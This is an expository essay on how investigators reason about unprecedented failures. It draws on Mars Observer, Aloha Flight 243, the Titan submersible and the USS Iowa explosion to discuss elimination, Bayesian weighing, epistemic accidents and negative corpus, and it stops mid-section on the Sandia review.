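# Reasoning about unprecedented failures and untested explanations

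## What makes a failure unprecedented

An unprecedented failure is one with no earlier case of the same system, mechanism or scale on record. Investigators of ordinary failures depend on that record more than they usually notice. They know how often a given type of valve sticks, and they can compare a broken part with earlier broken parts. Without earlier cases, they have to work from physics, tests on similar hardware and whatever traces the event left. How far such reasoning can go is a question for forensic engineers, philosophers of science and statisticians. The loss of the American spacecraft Mars Observer in August 1993 is a nearly pure example of the difficulty, because the investigators had neither wreckage nor data from the moment of failure.

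### The loss of Mars Observer

NASA launched Mars Observer on 25 September 1992 to study the planet from orbit. It was the first American mission to Mars in 17 years and cost $980 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Failure of Mars Probe Blamed on Fuel Leak* (1994). The eleven-month cruise went well. The spacecraft had to fire its main engines to brake into orbit, and the engines needed pressurised fuel and oxidiser. So on 21 August 1993 the onboard software was to open valves with small explosive charges and let high-pressure helium into the propellant tanks. Engineers worried that the shock might damage the transmitter's amplifier tubes if they were running, so the software switched the transmitter off beforehand for ten minutes, with another four for the tubes to warm up again. The signal stopped on schedule but never returned.

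NASA appointed a board of inquiry led by Timothy Coffey, research director of the Naval Research Laboratory. The *Mars Observer Mission Failure Investigation Board Report* (1993) describes how the board drew up 59 scenarios and applied four filters. The board kept only faults that could silence the spacecraft at once. It ruled out random faults, because one would have had to strike in a particular 14-minute window after eleven uneventful months. It also ruled out faults after which a signal should have returned within hours or days. From the rest, it kept the faults that the pressurization itself could have triggered.

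At the end of this, the board named a "most probable" cause. In this account, nitrogen tetroxide, the oxidiser, seeped past one-way valves during the cruise and condensed in cold tubing. The rush of helium then swept it into the fuel line, where it ignited on contact with the fuel. The tube burst, and the escaping helium spun the spacecraft until it could no longer communicate or keep its batteries charged. The board also listed three "potential" causes that it could not dismiss: a pressure regulator stuck open, an explosive initiator shot out of its valve into the fuel tank, and a short circuit in the power supply. It reached all four by elimination, which can miss the true cause if nobody thought to list it.

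Nobody could check any of them on the spacecraft. In September controllers tried to wake a small separate beacon aboard, whose signal would have proved that the spacecraft was intact, but they heard nothing. Nobody realised until the board was writing its report that controllers had already commanded the spacecraft into a "safe" mode in which the beacon could not switch on, so the silence did not show whether the spacecraft was intact. The Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), which ran the mission for NASA, held its own inquiry and reached broadly the same view, but JPL's *Potential Causes of the Loss of Mars Observer Identified* adds two candidates: a pulse from the explosive charges, which hung the main computer in a state where the backup could not take over, and a failed part that kept both transmitters from powering on.

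### Diagnosis and forecast

It is sometimes possible to forecast how likely a failure is to recur before diagnosing its cause. The board could not show that leaking oxidiser had destroyed Mars Observer, but it could show that the plumbing let oxidiser collect where it did not belong. It wrote that "in any case" NASA must correct this before a similar spacecraft flew to another planet. Three years later, NASA's *Isolate the Propulsion Pressurization System from the Propellant Tanks* (1996) made this standing advice to designers, although the cause it cites is still only the "most probable" one.

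Engineers can even forecast a failure before there is anything to diagnose. The Space Review's *Planetary orbit insertion failures (part 2)* describes how Soviet engineers, while assembling four Mars probes for launch in 1973, discovered that a transistor used throughout the spacecraft had aluminium leads instead of the specified gold ones. The aluminium leads corroded. The engineers estimated that each probe had about a 50% chance of losing a vital system before arrival, but they had no time to replace the parts and launched all four. On Mars 4, two of the main computer's three channels failed after the first course correction, and the probe flew past the planet.

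The board's first general criticism of Mars Observer was that the transmitter should have stayed on during critical events, since the cause of the failure would then very likely be known. In 1999 NASA lost Mars Polar Lander. Young explained in *Testimony of Thomas Young, Chairman of the Mars Program Independent Assessment Team* that the lander's design prevented any communication from shortly before it separated from its carrier until after touchdown. NASA never heard from it again, and the reviewers were again left with several possible causes.

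### A new system, a new mechanism, a new scale

People call a failure unprecedented for at least three reasons, and the reason determines how much of the old record still applies.

Sometimes only the system is new. Phobos 1, launched in July 1988, was the first of a new generation of Soviet interplanetary spacecraft. On 29 August controllers sent it a software upload with one wrong character, which switched off the attitude control. The solar panels drifted away from the Sun, the batteries drained, and the controllers found out four days later when the spacecraft missed a scheduled contact. No spacecraft of this type had failed before, since none had flown, but typing errors and flat batteries were familiar problems. Even with the cause fully diagnosed, nobody could infer from this one loss how often a similar error would slip through again.

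In other cases the system is familiar but the mechanism is new. Japan's H3 rocket had flown several times before its eighth vehicle lost a navigation satellite on 22 December 2025. The cone that carried the satellite was made of honeycomb panels with thin carbon-fibre skins, and workers had joined its sections with a bonding method that no rocket had used before. The skins came loose inside the joints during manufacture, and the shock of the nose cone's separation then tore the structure apart. Reviewers had considered heat damage to the panels but had not thought of internal debonding, according to Mynavi News' *H3ロケット8号機の失敗はどうすれば防げたのか* (2026). The mechanism was new to rocketry, but other industries had used the bonding method for some time and may already have recorded similar failures.

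A failure can also be new only in scale, whether in size, number or duration. Mars Observer is an example if the board was right. Its check valves were of a type that had been used in Earth orbit and was known to leak a little. The original plan was to pressurize the tanks five days after launch. AIP's *Final Report Issued on Mars Observer Loss* (1994) reports that in February 1992 managers postponed this until the approach to Mars, because other spacecraft had run into trouble after early pressurization. The valves now had to hold for eleven months in the cold, more than sixty times as long. JPL's tests on identical valves suggested that one or two grams of oxidiser would leak through in that time even if every valve worked properly, and the board thought that even a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line was serious. The delay was meant to prevent a known kind of failure, but it may have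 caused an unprecedented one. The board called relying on past service in this way a "heritage trap".

### Untested and untestable explanations

To an investigator, an explanation is a claim about what caused one particular failure. An untested explanation is one that somebody could check but nobody has. For example, in the final days of the Mars Observer inquiry, the board learned that the launch rocket's first stage had shut down by running out of fuel, which might have jolted the spacecraft hard enough to break a pressurization line. The break would have caused no harm and shown no sign until eleven months later, when helium rushed into the line and escaped through the break. The board had no time to investigate this possibility and recommended that NASA do so.

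An untestable explanation is one that no available observation or experiment would count against. Time's *Lost in Space* noted that within days of the loss, a fringe group was claiming that NASA had destroyed the probe to hide a Martian civilization. A later book, *Dark Mission*, repeated a version of the claim, which the space writer James Oberg examined in The Space Review's *The dark side of space disaster theories*. Parts of it were easy to test, and failed. The book treats the silencing of the transmitter as inexplicable, but the published flight rules required it, and controllers had done the same thing several times earlier in the mission. If a believer counts the flight rules as part of the cover-up, however, no document can count against the central claim. This makes the explanation untestable, more than the strangeness of the idea does.

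The board's own candidate explanations can be tested even though the spacecraft is out of reach. One is that an initiator might have shot out of its valve. British Aerospace had seen this happen with European valves of very similar design, at about 200 metres a second. The board had valves from the Mars Observer test lot examined and found about half of the threads eroded, though none of the valves had ejected its initiator. A long run of firings with no ejection would be strong evidence against this explanation, though it would not settle what happened near Mars.

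### Could have caused it, did cause it

Nearly everything the board learned was evidence of what the hardware could do. The leak tests used valves of the same make, and the short circuit became a candidate because a spare power unit, opened for inspection, had three of ten diodes out of line. For the burst fuel line, the board had a chain of steps (seepage, condensation, mixing, ignition, rupture, spin) and some support for most of them. The mixing had the least support. Computer simulations gave pressures far above what the hot titanium could bear, but only on the assumption that oxidiser and fuel mixed completely. When an Air Force laboratory put the two together in similar tubing, most of the trials produced no pressure pulse, though one trial with four grams of oxidiser bulged the steel tubes of the test rig. The board wrote that its calculations "do not prove" that the mixing took place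 or caused the failure.

Others were less restrained. The Los Angeles Times opened its story by saying the panel had concluded that the spacecraft leaked enough fuel to cause an explosion, although it conceded further down that nobody knew for certain. Oberg, who is usually wary of loose claims, wrote that it was clear in hindsight "what almost certainly happened". Neither had evidence beyond the board's. When a mechanism works in bench tests and fits a plausible story, people easily go from saying it could have caused a failure to saying it did.

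Even a small trace of the event itself can close the gap. In December 2025 NASA lost contact with MAVEN, another Mars orbiter, as it passed behind the planet in apparent good health. Engineers later found fragments in recordings from the ground antennas that showed the spacecraft was turning 2.7 times a minute when it emerged, according to CBS News' *NASA declares end of mission for long-lasting Mars orbiter* (2026). NASA's reviewers concluded from this that the rotation had let the batteries drain. They had not established by June 2026 what set it spinning, according to Live Science's *'In an unrecoverable state'* (2026). Even so, MAVEN's spin was measured, whereas Mars Observer's is the last step of a conjecture.

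### Weighing two causes with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a theorem of probability, gives the arithmetic for moving from what could have happened towards what probably did. Let A and B be two rival causes and E the evidence. The prior is the probability of a cause before the evidence comes in, the likelihood is the probability of the evidence if that cause is the true one, and the posterior is the probability of the cause afterwards. In odds form the rule is:

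P(A | E) / P(B | E) = P(A) / P(B) × P(E | A) / P(E | B)

In words, the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the ratio of the likelihoods.

The first suspected cause of Mars Observer's silence in 1993 was a transistor in the spacecraft's clock, because transistors from the same production lot had failed in a ground test of another satellite. Let A be a burst fuel line and B a failed clock, and suppose that an engineer initially thinks the clock three times as probable, so the prior odds of A to B are 1 to 3. (The board put no numbers on its scenarios; these are only for illustration.) The evidence E is that the silence lasted. A burst line would very probably cause lasting silence, so let the probability of E given A be 0.8. Simulations showed that if the clock had failed, the transmitter would still have come on, and antennas on Earth should have picked up a signal after about an hour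 and a half. The silence would have lasted only if the backup clock had failed too, so let the probability of E given B be 0.02. The likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.02, or 40, and the posterior odds are 1/3 × 40, or about 13 to 1 in favour of the burst line. If one of the two explanations must be right, the probability of a burst line has risen from 25% to 93%.

The 93% depends on that "if". Adding the stuck regulator, with the same prior as the burst line and the same likelihood of 0.8 (a burst tank is just as silent as a burst tube), lowers the clock to about 4% and leaves the other two at about 48% each. The burst line loses almost half its probability to a rival that explains the evidence equally well, though no evidence has counted against it. A "most probable cause" can therefore be less likely than not. Because the likelihood ratio between the burst line and the regulator is 1, no amount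 of further silence will separate them, and any preference an investigator has between them comes from the priors. The two boards could therefore work from the same silence and still differ, and the head of JPL's inquiry remarked that they had "weighted the various hypotheses slightly differently".

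## Whether engineers could have foreseen it

After an unprecedented failure, people soon ask who should have seen it coming. Most research on disasters assumes that somebody could have. In the 1970s the British sociologist Barry Turner studied a series of accidents, found that ignored warnings had preceded them, and called them "failures of foresight". On this view, an inquiry can always find a point where a more attentive person would have prevented the failure.

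The sociologist John Downer (2010), in *Anatomy of a Disaster*, argued that engineers could not have foreseen some accidents. In these "epistemic accidents", a machine fails because engineers believed something false about it, although they had good reasons to believe it at the time.

### An argument from the limits of testing

Downer's argument has four steps:

1. Engineers cannot try out a design under every condition that it will meet in service, so they test it under conditions that stand in for the real ones.
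2. To judge whether a test is close enough to real service, they need a theory about which conditions matter.
3. Any such theory can be false, even when the evidence for it is good.
4. Some designs will therefore pass every test that careful people have reason to run, and later fail because of something that the theory left out.

Few people would dispute the first step, since a perfectly realistic test of an airliner would take decades and use up hundreds of aircraft. The second step matters more than it seems to, because a false theory can shape the tests meant to check it. For the third, Downer relies on philosophers and sociologists of science who hold that no experiment settles a fact beyond all doubt. He accepts that there is a truth about whether a machine will fail, and that some theories have much better support than others. He claims only that nobody has a procedure for identifying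 all the false ones in advance.

If the first three steps hold, epistemic accidents must happen sometimes. But the argument doesn't establish how often they happen or whether any particular accident was one. Almost any fatal mistake would have shown up in some test, so the dispute in a real case is usually about whether anyone had reason to run that test.

### Normal accidents and negligence

Downer modelled his term on Charles Perrow's "normal accident". In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow, a Yale sociologist, argued that in certain systems small faults will sooner or later combine into a disaster that nobody could have predicted. One of his examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant, where several ordinary faults combined. Moisture from a blocked filter tripped the valves that controlled the flow of cold water into the cooling system. The backup valves were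 closed too, and a tag hanging from a switch hid the light that would have alerted the operators. Then a relief valve malfunctioned, and its indicator light gave a false reading. Perrow thought such combinations were most likely in systems that are both complex, meaning that their many parts interact in unfamiliar ways, and tightly coupled, meaning that one event follows another too fast for anyone to step in.

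In an epistemic accident, a single part can fail in a simple system, without an unlucky combination of faults, because engineers were wrong about how the part behaves. Downer expects this most often in novel designs, such as a panel made from a new composite material. The same failure is likely to recur until somebody corrects the mistake, because a false belief about a material affects every machine that depends on it. By contrast, the exact run of faults at Three Mile Island may never occur again, and engineers learned nothing new about valves from it.

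Negligence, by contrast, involves people failing to act on what their profession already knows. In January 2024 a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, broke out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 as it climbed away from Portland. Existing theory of aircraft structures was enough to explain the failure. In *What Boeing’s Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, Downer attributes it to a simple manufacturing or maintenance error that people could have prevented.

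### Aloha Airlines Flight 243

Downer's main example of an epistemic accident is an older one, from 28 April 1988. An Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 had just levelled off at 24,000 feet on its way from Hilo to Honolulu when an 18-foot section of the upper fuselage tore away. The escaping air swept a flight attendant overboard, and eight other people suffered serious injuries. The pilots managed to land on Maui.

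Boeing's engineers knew that fuselages crack with age as each flight pressurises and depressurises the cabin. They weren't very worried, because they believed that cracks grew slowly enough for routine inspections to catch them. If inspectors missed one, the engineers expected metal bands called tear straps to stop the crack and turn it aside, so that a small flap of skin would open and let the air out safely. The design allowed for a rupture of up to 40 inches, based on the engineers' estimate of the hole a broken engine blade would make, which they expected to be the worst damage.

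They tested these beliefs. In one test they pressurised and depressurised half a fuselage 150,000 times, twice the number of flights they had designed the aircraft for, and no major cracks appeared. In another they drove two 15-inch blades through a pressurised section, and the skin flapped open as predicted. When some 737s in service came near the end of their design life, Boeing bought an old airframe and tested it, again without surprises.

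The Aloha aircraft had made 89,680 flights, about 60% of the number that Boeing had simulated. But Boeing's test fuselage was new, its joints were sound and the laboratory was dry. The Aloha aircraft dated from 1969 and flew in warm, salty air. Its joints also had a manufacturing flaw. On early 737s, workers glued the overlapping edges of the skin panels with an adhesive that had to stay very cold until just before use, and the bond was sometimes poor. The FAA's *Boeing 737-200*, a history of the accident by the American aviation regulator, describes how moisture entered the joints and corroded them, the glue failed, and the rivets had to carry a load that the designers had meant for the glue. Small cracks then started at many neighbouring rivet holes. Engineers call this multiple-site damage, and it is dangerous because the cracks can link up suddenly. On Flight 243 they formed a single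 crack too long for the tear straps to contain.

Boeing's engineers left salt, age and bad glue out of their test because they thought the number of pressurisations was what mattered. Because the test varied only that number, it could not show them that they were wrong.

The National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, instead gave the probable cause as the failure of Aloha's maintenance programme to detect the damage, in its report *Aloha Airlines, Flight 243, Boeing 737-200, N73711*. Its members voted 4 to 1 for this finding and added that laxity at Boeing and the FAA had contributed, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Probers Blame Aloha Airline in Fatal Accident*.

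### Warnings on record

The NTSB has a good case, given the history of the joint. According to the FAA, the first report of corrosion came in 1970, and Boeing told airlines that year to seal the joints. In 1972 Boeing asked them to inspect for corrosion and gave new aircraft a thicker joint that did not depend on glue. In 1974 it also asked them to look for fatigue cracks, before anyone had found one. By 1987 inspectors had found cracks in four of the joints, and Boeing issued an alert that covered all of them. The FAA required inspections of only two, partly because those seemed most likely to crack and partly because of the amount of work involved. The joint that tore open the next year was not one of the two, although inspectors had already found cracks in its counterpart on the other side of the fuselage.

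The airline's own record was worse. Its flights averaged 24 minutes, so its aircraft were pressurised about twice as often as Boeing had assumed, yet it scheduled major inspections by hours flown. It also split each of these inspections into 52 packages so that the aircraft could fly again the next morning. One of the two joints it was required to inspect had cracks that the prescribed electrical test would have revealed. Investigators could not establish whether the airline had done that test badly or not at all. After the accident, they found bulging skin and popped rivets on almost every 737 in the airline's fleet. A passenger recalled noticing a crack in the fuselage as she boarded, but she had not told the crew.

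Downer replies that warnings look like warnings only in hindsight. Experts could look at the cracks without seeing a danger because they did not know that small cracks might join up. He adds that nearly all technical work looks untidy up close. Aloha protested that the aircraft complied with every FAA requirement and that its maintenance was no worse than usual. Downer notes that the airline faced few sanctions, if any.

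The FAA, which the NTSB had also criticised, supports part of this. It concedes that the joint's history was widely known but that people did not fully understand what it implied. When manufacturers drew up extra inspections for ageing aircraft in the 1980s, they left out the 737's thin fuselage skin because they thought a rupture would be obvious and harmless. The false belief about tear straps therefore weakened the inspections that might have made up for it.

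But Downer's reply works better for Boeing than for the airline. People could probably have prevented the accident even though nobody had predicted it. Aloha's mechanics did not need a correct theory of cracks to carry out a test the regulator had already ordered. Boeing had stopped using the glued joint sixteen years before the accident, without foreseeing how badly it could fail. Boeing or the FAA could have insisted on a permanent repair to the older aircraft.

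Downer grants that some readers will prefer a conventional explanation of the Aloha accident. He says his argument does not depend on the example, and logically it does not. But he offers no rule for recognising an epistemic accident, and he is aware that companies might use the idea to escape blame.

### The Titan submersible

One rough check is whether competent outsiders shared the false belief at the time. Outsiders, including the regulator, shared the one about the tear straps, but several did not share the one about *Titan*.

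The American company OceanGate built the submersible *Titan* to carry paying passengers to the wreck of the *Titanic*, about 3,800 metres down. *Titan* imploded during a descent on 18 June 2023, killing all five people aboard. The main part of its hull was a carbon-fibre cylinder. Aircraft makers have long experience with this material, but the air inside an aircraft pushes outwards and stretches the hull, whereas deep water squeezes a submersible's hull. Carbon fibre had no track record for that use, according to the US Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025).

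*Titan* was therefore the sort of novel design in which Downer would expect epistemic accidents. But his definition also requires good grounds for the false belief, and OceanGate had few. In 2013 Boeing had studied the idea for the company and judged it feasible with a hull 7 inches thick. Boeing warned that the layers of carbon fibre might separate and that damage from small impacts could accumulate, and recommended scanning the hull for hidden defects. OceanGate made the hull 5 inches thick, and the Coast Guard found no evidence that the company ever scanned it.

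OceanGate also had its own failures to learn from. It took its first full-size hull out of service because of damage. When it tested two scale models for a replacement, they imploded or nearly did at less than 3,000 metres. OceanGate attributed this to wrinkles in the carbon fibre and decided to build the new cylinder from five layers bonded with adhesive. The NTSB's *Hull Failure and Implosion of Submersible Titan* (2025) points out that the company never made a scale model this way and never tested such a hull to destruction. It relied on calculations that assumed a perfectly shaped cylinder, so it never learned how strong the real one was or how it would fail.

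The new hull did pass a pressure test equivalent to 4,200 metres, and it reached the *Titanic* 13 times. But so short a record can't rule out a high failure rate in a new system, and this hull was getting weaker. At the end of its 80th dive, in 2022, people inside and on the surface heard a loud bang. OceanGate's chief executive, Stockton Rush, decided that the submersible had shifted in its frame. His staff plotted strain readings from the hull against time, which made it hard to compare dives. After the accident, the NTSB plotted the same readings against depth, a variant of a standard method in materials testing. It found that after the bang, parts of the hull responded to pressure near the surface differently than before, probably because layers had separated. The investigators benefited less from hindsight here than at Aloha, because OceanGate already had the data and needed only a standard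 method to analyse it.

The NTSB did not establish the whole cause. *Titan* reached the depth of the *Titanic* twice more after the bang, so something must have damaged it further before the last dive. It had spent a winter outdoors, where water in the hull could have frozen, and a ship had then towed it about 2,900 nautical miles across open ocean. Investigators could not tell whether either had caused the further damage, but they could still conclude that the company had no good reason to think the hull was safe.

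### Listing the ways a system can fail

The US Coast Guard also found no evidence that OceanGate had carried out a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) or anything equivalent. The American armed forces introduced this method in 1949, and Ford adopted it in the late 1970s after controversy over fires in its Pinto car (Ladkin, *A Tutorial on Varieties of Possibility Analysis*, 2025).

An FMEA of *Titan* might have gone as follows. Engineers divide the vessel into parts and write down what each has to do. The cylinder, for example, has to withstand the pressure, and the glue at either end has to hold the titanium rings in place. For each part, they list the failure modes, which are the ways it could stop doing this. One failure mode for the cylinder is that its layers separate. The engineers then work out how each failure would affect the whole vessel. Several thin layers buckle more easily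 than one thick wall, and a buckled hull implodes. Next, the engineers rank the failure modes by severity and likelihood and choose remedies for the worst ones, such as a thicker hull, a test to destruction or regular scans. If the design changes, they repeat the analysis.

The Coast Guard thinks a failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) could have made *Titan* much safer. But Boeing had already told OceanGate about many of the failure modes it would have listed, and the company neglected many of them to save time and money. *Titan* is therefore good evidence that ignoring known failure modes is dangerous, but weaker evidence that an FMEA can find unknown ones.

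Ladkin, who works on system safety, asks of possible failures, "How do you know you have got them all?" The reviewers of the H3 rocket, for example, had overlooked internal debonding. Engineers have no generally agreed way to answer Ladkin's question. One handbook tells the team to brainstorm. The international standard for failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) gives no advice, and Ladkin writes that he tried to persuade the committee responsible to add some and failed. Philosophers use the term "unconceived alternative" for a possibility that nobody has thought of.

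Ladkin thinks engineers can sometimes choose a small vocabulary for describing a system and then prove that they have covered everything it can express. His example is a single-track railway divided into sections called blocks, where a train is either in one block or crossing between two neighbouring ones. Many descriptions of the line are logically equivalent, and grouping these together leaves few enough distinct situations for engineers to check each one for a possible collision. But the proof covers only what the vocabulary can describe, which doesn't include a train hitting a fallen tree or a load dropped by a helicopter.

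Even a complete list of failure modes would not have been enough to foresee the 737's failure. Boeing's engineers had thought of a cracked fuselage skin, but they were wrong about its effect. In an FMEA, they might well have entered "skin cracks" as the failure mode and "small flap opens, air escapes safely" as the effect, and given it a low rank. The effects in such a table come from the same theories and tests as the design.

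### More analysis or more experience

Investigators who think a failure was foreseeable usually recommend more testing and analysis beforehand. The NTSB concluded that OceanGate should have built scale models by the method it meant to use for the real hull, tested them, and worked out how many dives that hull could survive. After the Aloha Airlines Flight 243 accident, the board recommended that every new type of airliner undergo a full-scale fatigue test lasting at least two projected service lives. Boeing's half-fuselage had already passed a test of roughly that length. Regulators later introduced more specific rules because of what they had learned from the accident. Manufacturers must now show by full-scale testing that widespread fatigue cracking will not occur within an aircraft's design life, and airlines must run programmes to control corrosion.

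Downer draws a different lesson, that aircraft became reliable mainly because manufacturers changed their designs slowly and learned from each failure. They were slow to replace aluminium with composites, for instance, because doing so meant giving up decades of knowledge about how aluminium ages. Downer quotes the head of the FAA, who told Congress in 1980 that understanding aircraft was "a fifty-, sixty- or seventy-year process". Thousands of people died in the failures that produced this knowledge, and much of it applies only to designs like the old ones. A company that builds a single submersible cannot copy the way engineers manage reliability in aviation, which Downer argues in a later paper is highly specific to that field.

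Service experience can also mislead. Before 1988, the 737 fleet's record, like the tests, had seemed to confirm that the tear straps worked. Engineers are more likely to notice evidence against an assumption if somebody has written the assumption down. After a battery fire on a Boeing 787 at Boston, the NTSB stressed the need to write assumptions down, as the safety engineer Squair (2014) observed in *NTSB report on Boeing 787 APU battery fire at Boston Logan*.

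Investigators also can't learn from a failure unless they can find out what failed. The Aloha pilots landed their aircraft, so investigators could inspect the broken joint. If it had vanished over the ocean, Downer writes, other 737s would surely have failed in the same way. Something similar had happened with the Comet, the first jet airliner. When one broke up over the Mediterranean in January 1954, investigators could not work out why. They traced the cause to metal fatigue at the corners of the square windows only after another Comet broke up in April on a flight from Rome.

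## Finding a cause by ruling out the others

When the wreckage does not show what failed, investigators often list the possible causes and cross them off until one remains. The Mars Observer board reached its "most probable" cause this way. Philosophers call the method elimination, and its simplest form is:

1. The cause is A, B or C.
2. It is not B.
3. It is not C.
4. Therefore it is A.

Logicians call this argument a disjunctive syllogism. It is valid, which means that if the premises are true, the conclusion must be true. It doesn't require direct evidence of A, which makes it attractive after a fire or an explosion, when most of that evidence is gone.

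But this method works only if the list includes the true cause and every exclusion is correct. An investigator can make the list complete by adding "or something else", which philosophers call the catch-all hypothesis, but no test can rule out "something else". Small doubts about the exclusions also add up. Suppose investigators have ruled out seven causes and are 95% sure about each. If their possible mistakes are unrelated, the chance that they are right about all seven is 0.95 to the power of seven, or about 70%.

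### Negative corpus

Fire investigators know this problem well, because a fire can consume whatever started it and an arsonist can take the lighter away. Some have long relied on a method called negative corpus. They rule out every known ignition source in the area where the fire began, and treat this as proof of another source for which they have no evidence. Suppose a fire began behind a sofa, where there was only an unplugged lamp and an extension lead with no electrical damage. An investigator using this method might conclude that somebody set fire to the sofa with a match.

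But nobody has found a match or seen anyone holding one. The investigator has treated the lack of evidence for other causes as evidence for this one, a fallacy called an appeal to ignorance. The list of possible causes may also be incomplete, since a cigarette or a phone charger could have started the fire and burned away. The conclusion is nearly untestable too, because if a search of the ashes turns up no match, the investigator can reply that the arsonist took it away.

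The National Fire Protection Association, an American standards body, rejected negative corpus in the 2011 edition of NFPA 921, its guide to fire and explosion investigation. Smith (2012), in *The Death of Negative Corpus*, welcomed the change and called the method improper and unethical. He argued that opinions reached this way also fail the Daubert criteria, which American courts use to decide whether expert evidence is reliable. Smith blamed both the appeal to ignorance and the disjunctive syllogism. His criticism of the syllogism is slightly unfair, because the syllogism is valid and the fault usually lies in the premise that the list of possible causes was complete.

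Smith conceded that parts of the profession still used negative corpus. Its defenders can fairly say that every investigation involves elimination, since testing explanations means discarding those that fail. They can add that a strict ban would help arsonists who leave no trace. The 2014 edition of NFPA 921 still condemned negative corpus, but it partly accommodated these defenders by describing the process of elimination as an integral part of the scientific method.

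An investigator can legitimately name the explanation that survives elimination as the cause if there is evidence for it besides the failure of its rivals, and if it has passed a test it could have failed. If its only support is that the other explanations have been ruled out, the investigator is using negative corpus, however careful the elimination was. Petrol soaked into the sofa would be evidence of arson even though the match had vanished. Without the petrol or similar evidence, the investigator should report the cause as undetermined.

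### The explosion aboard the USS Iowa

On 19 April 1989 the American battleship *Iowa* was preparing to fire its 16-inch guns in an exercise north-east of Puerto Rico. In the centre gun of the second turret, the crew had loaded a projectile and rammed in five bags of propellant behind it. The propellant ignited before they could close the breech, and the explosion and fire killed 47 sailors.

*Battleships* (1991), a report by the General Accounting Office, which investigates for Congress, records six previous fatal powder explosions in American battleship turrets since the turn of the century. In four, hot gas or embers from an earlier shot had probably ignited the next charge. Another began when a loaded gun fired as the crew opened the breech, and another when an electrical fault dripped molten metal on a powder bag. None of these causes fitted the explosion on the *Iowa*, whose centre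 gun had not fired that day.

Rear Admiral Richard Milligan led the Navy's inquiry, and Captain Joseph Miceli led its technical team. Before Milligan came aboard the next day, people clearing the turret had moved bodies without accurately recording where they lay and had thrown damaged equipment overboard, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *The USS Iowa Tragedy*.

The technical team began with a fault tree. Lefeave and Doran, engineers who worked on the tests at the Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, describe this as a way to identify every possible cause, collect evidence for or against each one, and estimate the probability of any that remain. The team first considered seven accidental causes: friction, flame, compression, impact, static electricity, radio waves, and a defect in the ammunition.

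A naval officer who reviewed the inquiry for Proceedings, the magazine of the US Naval Institute, gives the fullest account of how the team excluded them. The propellant dated from the 1940s but still contained enough stabilizer. The silk bags took three and a half minutes to catch fire when the team held a cigarette lighter to them, but the explosion came only about 30 seconds after the ramming. The team measured at most 0.5 kilovolts of static on the bags, then applied 25 kilovolts without effect. The primer, a small electrical cartridge that normally sets off the charge, was found unfired.

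Because the rammer, the hydraulic arm that pushes ammunition into the gun, had gone about 21 inches too far, the team also tested impact and compression. It rammed bags at the speed meant for projectiles, and the worst result was a torn bag. It dropped bags from a 100-foot tower, and some broke open but none ignited. By September 1989 the Navy had spent $2.4 million and 45,669 hours on technical tests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Navy to Reopen Iowa Inquiry, Bans Firing Guns* (1990).

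Milligan told a Senate committee that the logic had seemed to him "inexorable and relentless". His investigators had ruled out an accident, so the explosion "must have been the result of an intentional act".

His list looks complete because "accident" covers every explosion that nobody intended. To rule out an accident, the Navy therefore had to rule out every way the propellant could have ignited unintentionally, including any that nobody had thought of. It also had to be right about each of the seven accidental causes it had listed. Outside scientists later broadly agreed with the Navy about five of them but disagreed about impact and compression.

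### The search for a detonator

Besides ruling out other causes, the Navy claimed to have found traces of a detonator. If it was right about the traces, its argument was legitimate.

The Navy changed its mind about the kind of detonator, however. When Milligan signed his report on 15 July 1989, investigators believed that the traces came from an electronic timer. The FBI's laboratory could not confirm this, and on 28 August the Navy's own technicians concluded that no timer or battery had been in the gun. Three days later the Chief of Naval Operations, Admiral Carlisle Trost, endorsed the finding that somebody had hidden a "detonation device" between the bags. The Navy announced this finding on 7 September. Miceli's final technical report did not set out the new design until 27 October. It described a plastic bag containing steel wool, a chlorine compound called calcium hypochlorite, and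 a glass tube of brake fluid. The rammer would have crushed the tube, and the chemicals would have mixed and caught fire.

The Navy was right to analyse the traces further, because the FBI had advised it to. If the Navy had inferred sabotage from the remains of a timer, it would have had to reconsider once that evidence was gone. It kept its conclusion, which suggests that the conclusion rested mainly on the failure of every accidental explanation.

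According to US Deadly Events' *USS Iowa No. 2 Turret Explosion, near Puerto Rico*, one admiral who reviewed the findings wrote that testing had "reduced the probability of causation to a single source", human intervention, and that the question now was who had the access, knowledge and motive. The Navy settled on Clayton Hartwig, the captain of the centre gun, who had died in the explosion, as the culprit. He had owned publications about improvised explosives and had taken out life insurance that named a shipmate as the beneficiary. An FBI psychological analysis also suggested that he had staged his own death.

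This evidence was weak. Hartwig had bought the insurance more than two years earlier, which Milligan's report did not mention. According to the naval history site Naval Gazing (2017), a sailor made a statement against Hartwig after two interrogations of eight and six hours, with a nine-hour watch between them. The sailor withdrew the statement when investigators asked him to confirm it, but officials continued to cite it. Even the *Iowa*'s captain, who thought the explosion was deliberate, did not believe Hartwig was responsible.

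The reviewer for Proceedings nevertheless found the Navy's case convincing, and some of his points are good. Milligan had come aboard expecting to find an accident and considered sabotage only after about three weeks. Regulations required him to give an opinion on the cause, so he could not decline to name one. An Army laboratory had agreed with the analysis of the residues. And when the Navy put its chemical device in another 16-inch gun and rammed the bags too far, they ignited after 25 seconds and left what looked like the same deposits. But the reviewer thought the Navy should have waited for its final technical report before holding a press conference, and that it might have avoided naming anyone.

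### Residues in the other guns

The deposits came from a groove in the copper band around the base of the projectile. As the explosion drove the projectile up the barrel, the edge of the band folded over and closed the groove, trapping its contents. The Navy found iron fibres there that looked like steel wool, along with calcium, chlorine, a fragment of plastic, and glycols, which are compounds found in brake fluid. It said ordinary contamination could not account for them, because only a chemical device had reproduced them in its tests. So the evidence meant to support the elimination also depended on ruling out other sources for the deposits.

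At Congress's request, the GAO asked Sandia National Laboratories, a Department of Energy weapons laboratory, to check the Navy's work. A team led by Richard Schwoebel took samples from turrets on the *Iowa* and two other battleships, and found similar levels of calcium and chlorine in all of them. Both elements occur in sea water. The glycols could have come from Break-Free, a cleaning fluid that the Navy used in the guns and had poured into the barrel in large quantities to free the projectile.

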